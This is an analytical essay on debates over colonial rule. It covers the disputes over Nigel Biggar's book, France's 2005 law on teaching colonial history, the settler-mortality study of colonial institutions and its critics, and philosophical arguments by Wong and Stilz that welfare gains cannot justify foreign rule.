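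In December, 58 Oxford scholars published an open letter, *Ethics and empire*, in The Conversation. They granted that Biggar had "every right" to hold his views and do his research, but said that his project asked "the wrong questions, using the wrong terms, and for the wrong purposes". They mainly objected to weighing the empire's benefits against its harms, arguing that Britain's abolition of the slave trade could not simply offset the Amritsar massacre or the destruction of the Tasmanians. This is a good objection, because the people who gained were often not the people who suffered, and a favourable total does not compensate those who were harmed.

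The signatories weakened their case by also declaring that good and evil are "useless to historians", because they made a moral judgement themselves in the same letter when they praised the poet Aimé Césaire's attack on colonialism as "morally powerful". Biggar, as a theologian, had a professional reason to make his moral judgements explicit.

People still disagree about whether anyone tried to stop the project. The open letter announced a boycott of what it called closed, invitation-only seminars, but did not ask for the project's closure. Priyamvada Gopal, a literary scholar at Cambridge, did call on Twitter for someone to shut it down. *The Times* reported that Oxford colleagues wanted Biggar's centre closed, and the press regulator made it print a correction. Biggar maintains that the report referred to the project rather than the centre, and that some of his colleagues had joined a campaign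 against it. The workshops went ahead from 2018 to 2022.

Bloomsbury commissioned Biggar's *Colonialism: A Moral Reckoning* but, by his account, dropped it in 2021 because public feeling did not favour it. William Collins published the book two years later.

### Lester's evidence against Biggar's book

In *The British Empire in the Culture War*, Lester (2023) made the most detailed attack on Biggar's book. He examined nine passages and argued that Biggar's mistakes consistently favour the empire, whereas honest mistakes would be random. One passage concerns Louis Riel, who in 1885 led a rebellion in Canada of the Métis, a people of mixed indigenous and European descent. At his trial, Riel said that settlement would make land seven times as valuable, so its owners would be no poorer if they kept one seventh of it. Biggar quoted this as if Riel accepted the settlers' claim to the rest.

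Lester, in *The British Empire Rehabilitated?*, supplies the sentences before and after the Riel passage that Biggar quoted. Just before it, Riel said that overcrowding at home gave the newcomers no right "to come and take the share of all tribes besides them". After it, he said that the government had made a treaty and failed to keep it. Biggar now accepts that he should have made clear that Riel was endorsing only the reasoning behind a voluntary surrender of land.

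Biggar had also accused a critic of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and prime minister of the Cape Colony, of passing off fiction as fact. The critic had quoted Rhodes as saying, with a racial slur, that he preferred land to Africans. Biggar said the line came from an 1897 novel by Olive Schreiner. Lester found the quotation in newspapers of the time, including the *Manchester Guardian*, along with Rhodes's explanation of what he had meant. Biggar has conceded this mistake as well.

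Biggar has not withdrawn his book's claim that human sacrifice remained part of royal funerals in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, as late as 1944. Lester replies that the claim rests on a single suspected murder, for which the authorities hanged three men without finding a body. The historian Richard Rathbone, who wrote the standard account, says that the killing "may or may not have taken place". In the notes to his reply, Biggar cites Gilley's biography of Sir Alan Burns, the colony's governor then, and adds that Gilley was relying on Rathbone. Even if the killing happened, one secret murder is weak evidence that the royal custom survived.

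The most serious dispute is over Tasmania, where the Aboriginal population collapsed within a few decades of British settlement. Biggar doubts that this was genocide and says that the historians Henry Reynolds and Dirk Moses reject the term for the same reasons he does. In his rejoinder on the University of Sussex site, Lester says that Moses identifies "genocidal processes" in Tasmania and told him that Biggar's claim was "totally disingenuous". Lester also says that Ann Curthoys, whom Biggar cites too, concludes that the term applies. Biggar has admitted that he was wrong to accept a report that settlers in Tasmania went to court for injuring Aboriginal people.

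Biggar admits three errors but says they are minor and that none is vital to his overall argument. He is right about each error separately, but his verdict that the empire was not essentially racist or violent depends on many such episodes, and each correction makes the empire look worse. Readers who can't check the other episodes have some reason to trust his account of them less.

Lester's claim that the errors favor the empire also calls for caution, because he picked the nine examples himself, and a critic of a pro-empire book will naturally look for mistakes that make the empire look better. His case for bias would be stronger if he had checked a random sample of the book's claims and found the same pattern.

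### Morrison on the critics' double standards

In 2024 Lester edited *The Truth About Empire*, in which sixteen historians answer Nigel Biggar. Biggar's name appears 376 times, according to *Unpicking imperial history* in Engelsberg Ideas. The fullest criticism of the collection is *Partisanship and parochialism in the history of the British Empire* (2025) by Alexander Morrison, a historian of the Russian Empire. Morrison discloses that he has known Biggar for more than 25 years and took part in the Oxford workshops. He had also supported the Ethics and Empire project in a letter to *The Times*, which Biggar mentions in *Further developments on Ethics and Empire* (2018).

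Morrison concedes a good deal to Biggar's critics, and because he is Biggar's friend, his concessions carry more weight than the same points from Lester. He thinks Biggar's focus on motives often led him to excuse violence and dispossession that people condemned even at the time. He praises Saul Dubow's chapter for exposing inaccuracies in Biggar's account of Rhodes. On Tasmania, he accepts the late Lyndall Ryan's argument that settlers deliberately exterminated the indigenous people, and he thinks Biggar relied too heavily on the controversial writer Keith Windschuttle.

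Morrison complains that historians don't examine anti-imperial books as carefully as pro-imperial ones. His example is Shashi Tharoor's *Inglorious Empire*, a popular attack on British rule in India. He thinks it is full of distortions, yet many undergraduate reading lists include it, and he can find only two thorough critiques of it. He also objects that Lester dismisses Tirthankar Roy's research on Indian famines on the basis of two blog posts, and Roy's criticism of the "drain" theory on the basis of a private email. Margot Finn, a contributor to the collection, faults Biggar for using mostly English-language sources, but Morrison found two references to works in other languages in the collection's own 835 endnotes.

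These criticisms are fair, but they don't correct any of Biggar's errors. They matter mainly to readers who assume a book is sound when specialists don't criticize it. Some specialists may have kept quiet because they liked the politics of Biggar's book.

Morrison himself overreaches in places. He calls the drain of Indian wealth a "nationalist myth" whose premises "cannot even be tested", but untestable premises cannot be shown to be false. Ferguson, who is not an Indian nationalist, accepted that there was a drain but thought it small.

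### The French law of 2005

In France, the dispute was about what the state could require teachers to teach. The law of 23 February 2005 recognised and compensated the harkis (Algerians who had fought on the French side) and French people who had left the former colonies, mainly Algeria. Christian Vanneste, a deputy from the governing party, had added a clause to Article 4 that required school curricula to recognise "the positive role of the French presence overseas, notably in North Africa".

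In March a group of historians led by Claude Liauzu published a petition against it in *Le Monde*. They objected to any official history and said the law imposed a lie about massacres, slavery and racism by mentioning only the positive role of colonization. In November the National Assembly voted 183 to 94 against repealing the clause. Césaire, the most revered figure in Martinique, refused to receive Nicolas Sarkozy, the interior minister and leader of the governing party, and Sarkozy called off his visit to the island.

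President Jacques Chirac then said that it was not for the law to write history. His government avoided another vote in parliament by asking the Constitutional Council whether the clause belonged in a statute. On 31 January 2006 the Council ruled that the content of school curricula was a matter for government regulation, and a decree removed the clause two weeks later. Neither the ruling nor the decree addressed whether the French presence had been positive. A neighbouring paragraph, which calls for university research to give the history of that presence "the place it deserves", stayed in force.

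Some historians applied Chirac's principle more widely than he did. In December 2005 nineteen of them also asked parliament to repeal provisions in the laws that banned Holocaust denial, recognised the Armenian genocide and declared the slave trade a crime against humanity. The nineteen included Pierre Vidal-Naquet, whose parents had died at Auschwitz, and Pierre Nora. The historians did not dispute that these crimes had happened.

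Twenty years later, on 24 December 2025, the lower house of Algeria's parliament took the opposite view and voted unanimously for a bill that declared French colonisation a crime and demanded an apology and reparations. Algerian deputies can claim to speak for the people France ruled, which French deputies in 2005 could not. They therefore have more standing to judge the wrong, but no special knowledge of what happened to wages or life expectancy.

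### Evidence and academic freedom

None of these disputes produced a new estimate of how people would have lived without colonial rule. On evidence, they mostly established whether particular sources supported an author's claims. Biggar misused Riel's speech and was wrong about the Rhodes quotation, and Gilley attributed his own argument to Lefebvre. The exchange over Tasmania went further, since even a friendly reviewer now thinks Biggar was wrong about whether settlers meant to destroy a people. That conclusion concerns one of the empire's worst episodes and can't be extended to Bengal or Nigeria.

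There is more agreement about academic freedom. In a 2017 letter to Times Higher Education, Jones and Cunliffe condemned the threats against Qadir and defended open debate. Lester, who had not signed the 2017 letters against Biggar, has since accepted that they and the campaign against Gilley were a mistake, according to Morrison. Taylor & Francis found that the review of Gilley's article had followed the journal's policy, and gave the threats as its only reason for withdrawing it. Neither the withdrawal nor the threats, therefore, settle whether Gilley was right.

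Gilley has continued to publish about empire, and Biggar entered the House of Lords as a Conservative peer in January 2025. Economic historians have continued their separate debate about living standards, and Roy published another essay on it in 2026.

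## The case that colonial institutions kept countries poor

The best-known economic argument against colonial rule is about the governments it left behind. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that European empires set up very different kinds of government in different places, and that these persisted after independence and explain much of the gap between rich and poor former colonies today. Gilley faulted their study for comparing colonies only with other colonies.

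Institutions here are the rules that govern political and economic life. Inclusive institutions protect most people's property and opportunities and limit what rulers can take. Extractive institutions let a small group take wealth from everyone else, for example through forced labour or insecure property. The theory is that Europeans built inclusive institutions where they could settle in large numbers, and that where disease or a dense local population prevented this, they built extractive institutions or took over the ones they found.

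### Why settlers mattered

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson start from the risk of dying overseas. Malaria and yellow fever killed many European newcomers, and early settlers in West Africa had about a one-in-two chance of dying within a year. People in Europe knew of the danger. In the 1780s a British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it considered the place too deadly even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

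Settlers who survived wanted the rights they would have had at home. Most early settlers in Australia were former convicts, and the law gave them little protection against the former jailers who owned much of the land. The settlers demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives. Britain resisted at first but gave way from the late 1840s.

Colonies with few settlers had nobody with the influence in London that larger settler communities had. Between 1930 and 1940 Britain kept £2.4 million in taxes from the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and gave the colony £136,000 in development grants. The political scientist Robert Bates found that British officials held down the price of cocoa in Ghana, where the growers were African, but supported the price of cereals in Kenya, where many of the commercial growers were European.

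The word "inclusive" also fits Kenya poorly, since its African majority gained little from the settlers' influence. In his published Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity*, Johnson (2025) says that Europeans in healthy places built more inclusive institutions "for themselves, not for local people".

According to the theory, colonial institutions survived independence partly because effective courts and limits on government are expensive to create, while a new ruler who inherits an extractive state can profit from it immediately. A small ruling group has more reason to keep the system because each member's share is larger. In settler colonies, people had already invested on the assumption that their property was safe, so they defended the rules that protected it. Forced labour is the clearest example of a colonial institution that persisted. Independent Guatemala reintroduced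 it for coffee growing and kept it until 1945, and Mobutu Sese Seko brought it back in Zaire, the former Belgian Congo.

### Using settler deaths to separate cause from correlation

Countries with secure property rights are richer on average, but this doesn't show that those rights made them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts, a third factor might cause both wealth and secure property rights, and experts who rate institutions may give higher scores to countries they know are rich.

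An instrumental variable is a way around this problem. It is a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. Acemoglu and his co-authors chose the death rate that European settlers could have expected. Their causal chain has five links:

settler mortality → European settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

If old death rates are linked to modern incomes only through institutions, the link reflects the effect of institutions on income. A country's present wealth can't have changed how many soldiers died there in 1830, so reverse causation can't explain the link.

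They had the necessary data for 64 former colonies. The death rates are for soldiers, sailors and bishops between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and come largely from the work of the historian Philip Curtin. For institutions they used a score from 0 to 10 by Political Risk Services, which rates countries for foreign investors. It measures how safe private investment was from seizure by the government, averaged over 1985 to 1995. They then estimated two equations:

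*R* = *ζ* + *β* log *M* + *δX* + *v*

log *y* = *μ* + *αR* + *γX* + *ε*

In the first equation, *R* is a country's score for protection against seizure and *M* is its settler death rate. In the second, *y* is its income per head in 1995. *X* stands for other factors, such as distance from the equator, and *δ* and *γ* are their effects. *ζ* and *μ* are constants, and *v* and *ε* capture everything the equations leave out. Because the equations use logarithms, doubling a death rate counts the same whether it starts at 20 or 200. The two numbers of interest are *β*, the effect of settler deaths on institutions, and *α*, the effect of institutions on income.

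The method, two-stage least squares, first predicts each country's score from its settler death rate, then relates income to the predicted score instead of the actual one. This should remove any part of the actual score that reflects a country's wealth or a rater's prejudice, because old death rates can't predict that part.

The estimate for *β* was −0.61 (standard error 0.13), so a country with twice the death rate of another scored about 0.4 points lower. Death rates alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimate for *α* was 0.94 (standard error 0.16), so one extra point on the scale multiplies income by about 2.6.

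With a single instrument, *α* is one slope divided by another. In Johnson's lecture, which uses newer data for 63 of the 64 countries, the slope of log income in 1995 on log settler deaths is −0.57. Dividing that by −0.61 gives 0.93, almost exactly the original result.

### Nigeria and Chile

The authors illustrate the estimate with two countries that lie close to the average relationship:

| | Nigeria | Chile |
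|---|---|---|
| **Settler deaths per 1,000 a year** | 2,004 | 68.9 |
| **Protection against seizure, 0 to 10** | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| **Income per head, 1995** | about $900 | about $11,400 |

Nigeria's death rate can exceed 1,000 because army statisticians assumed that a new arrival replaced each man who died. The logarithms of Nigeria's and Chile's death rates differ by 3.37. Multiplying by −0.61 gives a predicted score for Nigeria about 2.1 points below Chile's, close to the reported gap of 2.24.

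The second equation converts that gap into a difference in income. Multiplying 2.24 by 0.94 gives about 2.1, and *e* to the power of 2.1 is roughly 8. With Chile's institutions, then, Nigeria would in the long run be about eight times as rich, with an income of around $7,400. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* calls this a "7-fold" increase because it subtracts the original income. Chile was about 12.5 times as rich as Nigeria, so institutions would explain most of the gap but not all. The paper describes the result as an upper bound, since part of the difference in scores may be rater error. Its working-paper version (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2000) attributed about three quarters of income differences among former colonies to institutions.

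An ordinary correlation, with no instrument, gives an *α* of only 0.52, which implies that Chile's institutions would make Nigeria about three times as rich. It is odd that this estimate is lower than the one with the instrument, because if wealth also improves institutions, the ordinary correlation should exaggerate their effect.

The economist Brad DeLong calls the study "both incredibly strong and incredibly weak". In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, he argues that its method leads to one of two awkward conclusions. Either prosperity makes government much worse, which contradicts most of what political scientists know, or centuries-old death rates are a better measure of the important features of modern institutions than the assessments of experts who can observe them.

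"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" argues that a rating of investment risk captures only part of what matters about institutions, and that errors in it weaken the ordinary correlation with income. As a check, the paper uses a second measure, legal limits on the head of government, to correct for these errors. The estimate rises from 0.52 to 0.87, so measurement error could plausibly explain why the estimate based on settler deaths is higher than the ordinary one. Another possible explanation is that settler deaths are related to modern income in some way that doesn't involve institutions, which would inflate that estimate.

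### Disease as a cause of poverty

Disease itself is the obvious alternative explanation. The places where disease killed many Europeans still have a lot of malaria, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs has argued that malaria helps keep Africa poor.

Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that the diseases that killed European adults did much less harm to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local soldiers in the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000 a year, below the 15 per 1,000 among British troops in Britain. British troops there died at rates between 70 and 170 per 1,000. This is good evidence about healthy adults, but malaria mostly kills young children, and those deaths also harm families and economies.

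Controlling for present-day malaria lowered *α*, the estimated effect of institutions on income, to 0.69, and malaria had no statistically clear effect of its own. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* argues that even this understates the importance of institutions, because badly governed countries are worse at getting rid of malaria. A better test replaced the death rates with a record of which countries had yellow fever epidemics before 1900, and gave an estimate of 0.91. Yellow fever has mostly disappeared, so it can hardly be holding incomes down now. But many of the same countries also have malaria, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of institutions from that of disease.

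The paper also tests whether a few unusual countries produced the result. Without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, *α* rose to 1.28, though with a much larger margin of error. Without Africa, it fell to 0.58. Among African countries alone, settler deaths predicted institutions much less well, and the effect of institutions on income was no longer statistically significant on the paper's main measure. So the evidence that institutions explain why Africa is poorer than other former colonies is much stronger than the evidence that they explain why Niger is poorer than Ghana.

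### Albouy and the borrowed death rates

The longest dispute has been about the death rates. The economist David Albouy began circulating criticisms in 2004, and the *American Economic Review* later published a version as a comment with the same title as the study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. Albouy (2012) found that the study assigned 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. Angola, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon and Uganda, for example, all have a rate of 280 per 1,000.

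Albouy also objected to mixing the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers. Many of the soldiers were on campaign, when death rates could be higher than in barracks, and he thought the authors had combined the rates in a way that favoured their theory. After he corrected for these problems, settler deaths no longer predicted institutions reliably enough to serve as an instrument.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) rejected both criticisms in a reply also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. They argued that dropping almost 60 per cent of the sample was unjustified, because doctors, armies and life insurers had left plenty of evidence about which regions had similar diseases. They also said that most of the campaigns involved marching with little fighting, and that Albouy had misclassified at least ten cases.

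They also found that Albouy's preferred results depended heavily on one small country, the Gambia, which has a recorded death rate of 1,470 per 1,000 but a score for property protection of 8.27, higher than Chile's. They thought that score was out of line with the country's recent history. Removing the Gambia restored their result even in Albouy's smallest sample, of 28 countries.

Their main remedy was to cap every death rate at 250 per 1,000. A leading army statistician of the 1840s had given that figure as the maximum for the unhealthiest places, and they argued that anyone deterred by a one-in-four chance of death would care little whether the true risk was higher. With the cap, *β* strengthened from −0.61 to −0.94, and *α* fell from 0.93 to 0.82. They adopted the cap partly in response to Albouy, which is a reason for some caution, but they report that its exact level makes little difference.

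The cap gives the same death rate to 15 countries, all of them African, whose uncapped rates range from 280 in Angola to 2,940 in Mali. The instrument therefore can't help explain why those 15 countries differ from one another.

Albouy was right that the study's 64 countries provide less information than 64 independent observations would. In their reply, the authors adjusted for shared death rates, and the plausible range for *α* became 0.66 to 1.72. With Chile's institutions, Nigeria would be about four times as rich at the bottom of that range and about 47 times as rich at the top, far more than the actual gap between the two countries. When the authors also allowed for continent and distance from the equator, the uncapped data gave no upper limit for *α*, which they conceded was "cause for concern".

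Still, no plausible correction to the mortality data would reverse the broad pattern. British soldiers died at a rate of 8.55 per 1,000 in New Zealand and 483 per 1,000 in Sierra Leone, and contemporaries knew that New Zealand was healthier. Albouy's criticism weakens the precise estimate more than it weakens the claim that Europeans settled where they expected to survive.

### Skills, family ties and property

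Even if the death rates are sound, settlers brought more than laws. The economist Edward Glaeser and three co-authors argued in 2004 that they also brought their education and skills, which may have mattered more. In *Why Nobelists Fail* (2025), the economist Sanjay Reddy suggests another explanation, "Kith and Kin". Settler colonies had privileged ties with the countries their people came from, and he thinks those ties could explain the colonies' success without any role for better institutions.

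Settler mortality alone can't separate these explanations, because places with lower mortality had more settlers, who brought European law, European schooling and family ties to London. Reddy predicts that a variable for family ties would produce similar statistical results with a very different meaning, but he doesn't test this.

The 2001 study comes close to this test by controlling for each country's share of people of European descent in 1975. *α* barely changed, at 0.96, and the European share made no clear difference to income. This counts against Reddy, as does the fact that the result holds without the four richest settler countries. But the test is weaker than it looks because, in the theory, disease shaped institutions by limiting settlement. Comparing countries with similar shares of Europeans therefore removes much of the variation that the instrument depends on. In 2012 the same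 researchers repeated the test with the original death rates and an adjustment for countries that shared a rate, and the plausible range for *α* ran from 0.54 to 4.32.

Reddy's objection to the word "inclusive" is stronger. The early papers measured protection against seizure and limits on the executive, but not how many people owned property or whether most people could get schooling or choose their work. A country could therefore score well on investment risk while protecting mainly the property of a small elite. He points out that the 2002 paper never uses the word "inclusive", which became central only in Acemoglu and Robinson's popular book *Why Nations Fail* (2012).

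He also notes that settlers began by taking the property of the people already there. This doesn't refute the statistical finding, because secure property for settlers could still have encouraged investment after the land was taken. But since the theory's main examples of secure property began with mass seizures of land, their later prosperity is little evidence of how colonial rule treated the people it displaced.

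Reddy denies that the central idea was new. Dependency theorists such as Andre Gunder Frank had long argued that mining and plantation economies kept their colonial structure because local elites benefited from it. These theorists also blamed a world economy in which poor countries continued to export raw materials. The 2001 study can't test that part of the argument, because it places the main obstacle to growth inside each country.

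Finally, Reddy argues that successful governments have often bent property rights to promote development. South Korea is a difficult case for both sides. Johnson uses its divergence from North Korea as his leading example of what institutions can do, but by his own account South Korea was growing from 1960 and became a robust democracy only after 1980. The economist Jeffrey Frankel argues in *The Economics Nobel Prize and Settler Mortality* (2024) that because South Korea's institutional ratings rose after its economy took off, the improvement was more likely a result of growth than its cause. Its property rules may still have helped from the beginning, but inclusive political institutions can't have started the boom.

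### The reversal of fortune

The theory's two obstacles to settlement were disease and a large local population. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002), in *Reversal of Fortune*, found that the parts of the colonised world that were richest in 1500 tend to be among the poorest now. The Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires were among the wealthiest civilisations of their time, while North America, Australia and New Zealand were less developed.

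Nobody has income statistics for 1500, so "Reversal of Fortune" uses two substitutes. The first is the share of the population living in towns of more than 5,000 people, because only productive farmland with decent transport could feed large towns. This measure covers 41 former colonies, none in sub-Saharan Africa. The second is population density, which covers 91 former colonies. In both groups, places below the median in 1500 were on average about twice as rich in 1995 as places above it.

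Their explanation is that dense populations made extraction profitable. Conquerors could force people into mines and plantations, or take over existing tax and tribute systems. Thinly populated land had fewer people to exploit and more room for settlers. European governments misjudged which kind of colony would become rich. In Frankel's examples, the Dutch gave up their claim to what became New York in exchange for Suriname, and the French gave up Canada to keep the sugar island of Guadeloupe.

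Climate and location alone can't easily explain a reversal, since they stayed much the same after 1500. Cooler countries might have gained a late advantage from farming methods suited to their climate, but those methods reached North America well before the gap opened. "Reversal of Fortune" dates the change to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when industry was spreading. It argues that industry needed investment by many different people, and that few would invest where the powerful could take the proceeds.

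Johnson's lecture compares India with the United States. In 1700 Indian craftsmen made some of the world's best textiles, and English wool producers successfully lobbied to restrict imports of them. After Britain mechanised, cheap British cloth flooded India, and by the late nineteenth century Indian spinners probably supplied less than a quarter of their own market. Machine-made cloth would have hurt hand spinners under any government. But an independent India could have taxed British imports while it built its own mills, as the United States did, and colonial India could not make that decision.

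This is the best evidence in the authors' work that colonial rule actively held a country back, but it covers only part of India's decline. *India and the great divergence* estimates that the decline began well before British rule.

The reversal is also weaker evidence of harm than its name suggests. It is a change in countries' rank, and a country can fall in rank without becoming poorer if others grow faster. "Reversal of Fortune" says in a footnote that the change may owe more to new institutions in places that were poor in 1500 than to worse ones in places that were rich. It also doesn't assume that the prosperous societies of 1500 had secure property. A conqueror who kept an existing system of harsh tribute didn't help his subjects, but he may not have left them worse off than they were under the previous ruler.

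### The Nobel Prize and the question of contingency

In 2024 the three economists won the Nobel Prize "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". Cantoni and Yuchtman, in *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, credit them with pioneering the use of historical natural experiments to measure the effects of political institutions. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control expose similar cases to different conditions, somewhat as a laboratory experiment would. Economists now apply the approach to much smaller areas, such as neighbouring districts in Peru and Java, where it is easier to rule out other explanations.

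Cantoni and Yuchtman think readers have paid too little attention to how an institution's effect depends on the period. In their words, history's long shadow "shifts over time". The reversal of fortune fits this view well. Extractive rule caused smaller income gaps between countries before factories existed, because investors had fewer opportunities to lose.

The results don't mean that a country's colonial past fixes its future, and Frankel warns against reading them that way. Settler deaths explain about a quarter of the variation in institutions, and the original paper cites Meiji Japan as a country that gained from reform. But change has been slow on average. Johnson reports that the link between settler deaths and income was slightly stronger in 2023 than in 1995.

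### Colonies compared with colonies

Gilley is right that the 2001 study compares kinds of colonial rule with one another, not with independence. Acemoglu and colleagues say in a footnote that their subject is the effect of colonisation policy "conditional on being colonized".

Nigeria's income in 1995 was about $900. Without colonial rule it might have been $500 or $2,000, and the estimate of 0.94 would be the same in either case, because there are no data on how Nigeria would have developed uncolonised. The finding that Chile's institutions would make Nigeria eight times as rich compares two former colonies, and Chilean institutions were not the alternative to British rule in Nigeria in 1900.

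Ethiopia shows how far the study is from answering that other question. Gilley cites it as an uncolonised country that stayed poor, but the 2001 study counts it as a former colony, though Italy occupied it only from 1936 to 1941. It has the lowest income of the study's 64 countries and a low settler death rate of 26 per 1,000, taken from one short and well-managed military expedition. The authors kept it in because leaving it out would have helped their theory. That was fair for their purposes, but it means their evidence about colonial rule includes a country that some people use to represent independence.

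Critics of empire like the study because it traces present poverty to things colonial governments did, and most of the countries in it were not settler colonies. To conclude that colonial rule made those countries poorer, critics also have to assume that the countries would otherwise have had better institutions. That may well be true in many places, but it needs separate evidence, which Robinson and Leander Heldring later tried to supply for Africa.

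Defenders can point out that the richest former colonies are the ones where Europeans transplanted most of their own law and government, which resembles Ferguson's claim that the British Empire spread investment and the rule of law. The study gives less support to the idea that British rule was special. After adjusting for settler deaths, it found that former British colonies had somewhat better institutions, but that having been a British colony had a slightly negative overall effect on income.

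*Reversal of Fortune* warns that the original inhabitants of North America and New Zealand did not themselves become relatively rich, and that many did not survive colonisation. This is a larger problem for anyone who cites the settler colonies in defence of colonial rule.

Hong Kong and Singapore are better examples for defenders because most of the people who prospered there were not European. For the same reason, they fit poorly with a theory about European settlement. Malaysia was also under British rule and has the same recorded death rate as Singapore, 17.7 per 1,000, yet Singapore was about three and a half times as rich in 1995.

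## The case that welfare gains cannot justify foreign rule

Hong Kong was one of the richest places in Asia when Britain gave it up in 1997. Suppose British rule deserves all the credit. Wong argues that colonial rule could still have wronged its subjects, and points out that even in "successful" colonies such as Hong Kong and Singapore, British civil servants largely controlled the government. Several philosophers hold some version of this view. Put together, their argument runs:

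1. One party can wrong another while leaving them better off.
2. Outsiders who impose their rule on a people wrong them in this way, even if they govern well.
3. The benefits of such rule do not make it rightful unless the people have agreed to the exchange.
4. Colonised peoples did not agree to it.
5. So even if colonial rule left its subjects better off, that did not make it rightful.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4, and steps 1 and 2 support step 3. Step 4 is a historical claim, which Gilley rejects. The philosophical dispute is about the other steps.

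### The shelter, the burglar and the coach

Wong says that one person harms another by leaving them with lower welfare than they would otherwise have had, and wrongs another by giving them good reason for resentment. In Wong's first case, a racist manager refuses to let a homeless person into a shelter on a freezing night. The shelter then collapses and kills everyone inside. The homeless person suffers hypothermia but survives, so the refusal left them better off, but they still have good reason to resent it. Anyone who disagrees has to say that the manager's racism stopped being an offence against this person once the shelter collapsed. This case is enough to establish step 1.

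The shelter example is a poor model of colonial rule, though. It includes racial prejudice and an institution that acts on it, but the manager turned someone away, whereas colonial governments brought people under their control. The benefit in the example was also pure luck, and defenders of colonial rule do not claim that its benefits were accidental.

In another case, a burglar steals $1,000 and wakes the homeowner, who would otherwise have died when a faulty microwave exploded. The theft resembles the seizure of land and revenue. But the burglar saves the homeowner by accident, and very little that colonial governments did resembles that, because measures such as vaccinating a district were deliberate.

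The closest case is a selfish coach who wants only money and fame and keeps a gifted athlete subordinate throughout, but whose training serves them both by making the athlete a champion. A colonial government that built a port for its own exporters and thereby raised local wages was in much the same position, the main difference being that an athlete can usually leave.

The coach is also the case where wrongdoing is least obvious. If the coach does wrong the athlete, the wrong must lie in the subordination rather than the selfishness, since athletes have no claim to a coach who loves them. So the case that most resembles colonial rule supports the argument only if we already accept the disputed claim that keeping people in a lower position wrongs them even when they benefit.

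Wong also argues for this directly, by imagining two societies that are equally just in how they distribute everything. In one, people treat each other as equals, and in the other they live in a fixed hierarchy. Most people would prefer the first. Wong concedes that this preference might show only that hierarchy is bad in general, not that it wrongs anyone in particular, but replies that people who object to discrimination think of it as something done to a person rather than as a bad feature of the world.

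Wong's argument is persuasive about discrimination, but that focus limits its scope. Wong calls the wrong "relational injustice", which requires both prejudice against a group and formal institutions that put it into effect. Colonial governments that reserved privileges for white residents plainly meet both conditions, but an outside ruler without prejudice would not. The argument therefore counts against colonial rule as Europeans mostly practised it, rather than against all foreign rule.

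### Why benefits might not cancel the wrong

Wong gives two reasons why gains in welfare did not make up for this injustice. One is that colonial powers mostly produced the gains while pursuing their own interests, so the gains were never an attempt to make amends. This argument is weak where officials sincerely tried to help, and Biggar's defence of the British Empire relies on such cases.

The better reason is that income and equal standing are different goods. A higher wage does not make someone an equal, even under a well-meaning ruler. But people do trade one good for another, for example by putting up with an overbearing boss for better pay. Wong therefore has to explain why colonial rule was not a reasonable trade.

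Wong accepts that real consent could remove the wrong, but thinks most colonised peoples never gave it. They also had few ways to refuse the supposed bargain, since moving elsewhere was rarely practical. A defender might reply that accepting it would have been rational, whether or not anyone asked them. Wong answers that it would also have been rational for the homeless person to accept the manager's refusal rather than die, but the manager still wronged that person.

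That answer is right, but a different comparison explains it better. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient because a reasonable person would agree and the doctors can't ask the patient. When the patient is awake, the fact that a reasonable person would agree is no longer enough to justify operating. Colonial governments could have asked their subjects, so they can't rely on what those subjects would rationally have said.

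A further objection is that if no benefit can offset the wrong, nobody could ever compensate for it. Wong replies that a theory of a wrong can be true even if it offers no remedy. Wong also argues that compensation is possible, but only if the parties become equals, both regard the compensation as adequate, and the wrongdoer sincerely means to make amends. Under the last condition, a shelter manager who pays only to prevent a scandal has not compensated anyone.

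The demand for sincerity seems too strict. Courts award damages against people who feel no remorse, and those damages still have some value as compensation. The demand for equality matters more here, because it means clinics and railways could not have compensated colonial subjects while colonial rule continued.

The last objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. Colonial rule changed who met whom, so many people now living in former colonies would never have been born without it. It seems odd for them to regret something they owe their lives to, and odd to call something wrong without regretting it. Wong replies that the burgled homeowner can be glad the burglary happened and still hold it against the burglar. People can also regret that their benefits came with subjugation, when they might have had those benefits without it.

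The homeowner example is a good answer. Suggesting that the benefits might have come anyway reopens the factual question, because economic historians dispute whether they would have. Parfit's point also weakens the welfare defence more than it weakens Wong's argument. If today's Nigerians would not exist without British rule, that rule can't have made them better off than they would otherwise have been, unless existence itself counts as a benefit.

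### Making institutions as well as benefiting from them

Wong's definition doesn't cover an unprejudiced foreign ruler. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political theorist Anna Stilz tries to explain what would still be wrong with a reformed colonial government that protected its subjects' basic rights. She argues that people have two kinds of interest in their institutions. As "takers", they want security, fair courts and enough to eat, and as "makers", they want to create and sustain those institutions together by their own choice. A good colonial government could fully satisfy people's interests as takers while doing nothing for their interests as makers.

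Foreign rule can be wrong even when the people under it can vote. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave Libyans equal votes in an enlarged French republic. Libyans would have more rights than before, but she thinks they would still have a claim to their own political community. France could even hold a referendum across both countries and win it with French votes. Ireland, a partial real example, elected members to the British parliament from 1801, but its nationalists were still demanding self-government a century later.

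On Stilz's account, the Libyans lack a government they can affirm. A state has a claim to rule a population if it protects a minimum of basic rights and most people willingly support it, without fear or indoctrination. This is less demanding than individual consent, so a few anarchists do not make a state illegitimate. Good government might win people's support, but a government's claim to rule comes from that support. Rising wages therefore do not give a colonial government a claim to rule people who reject it.

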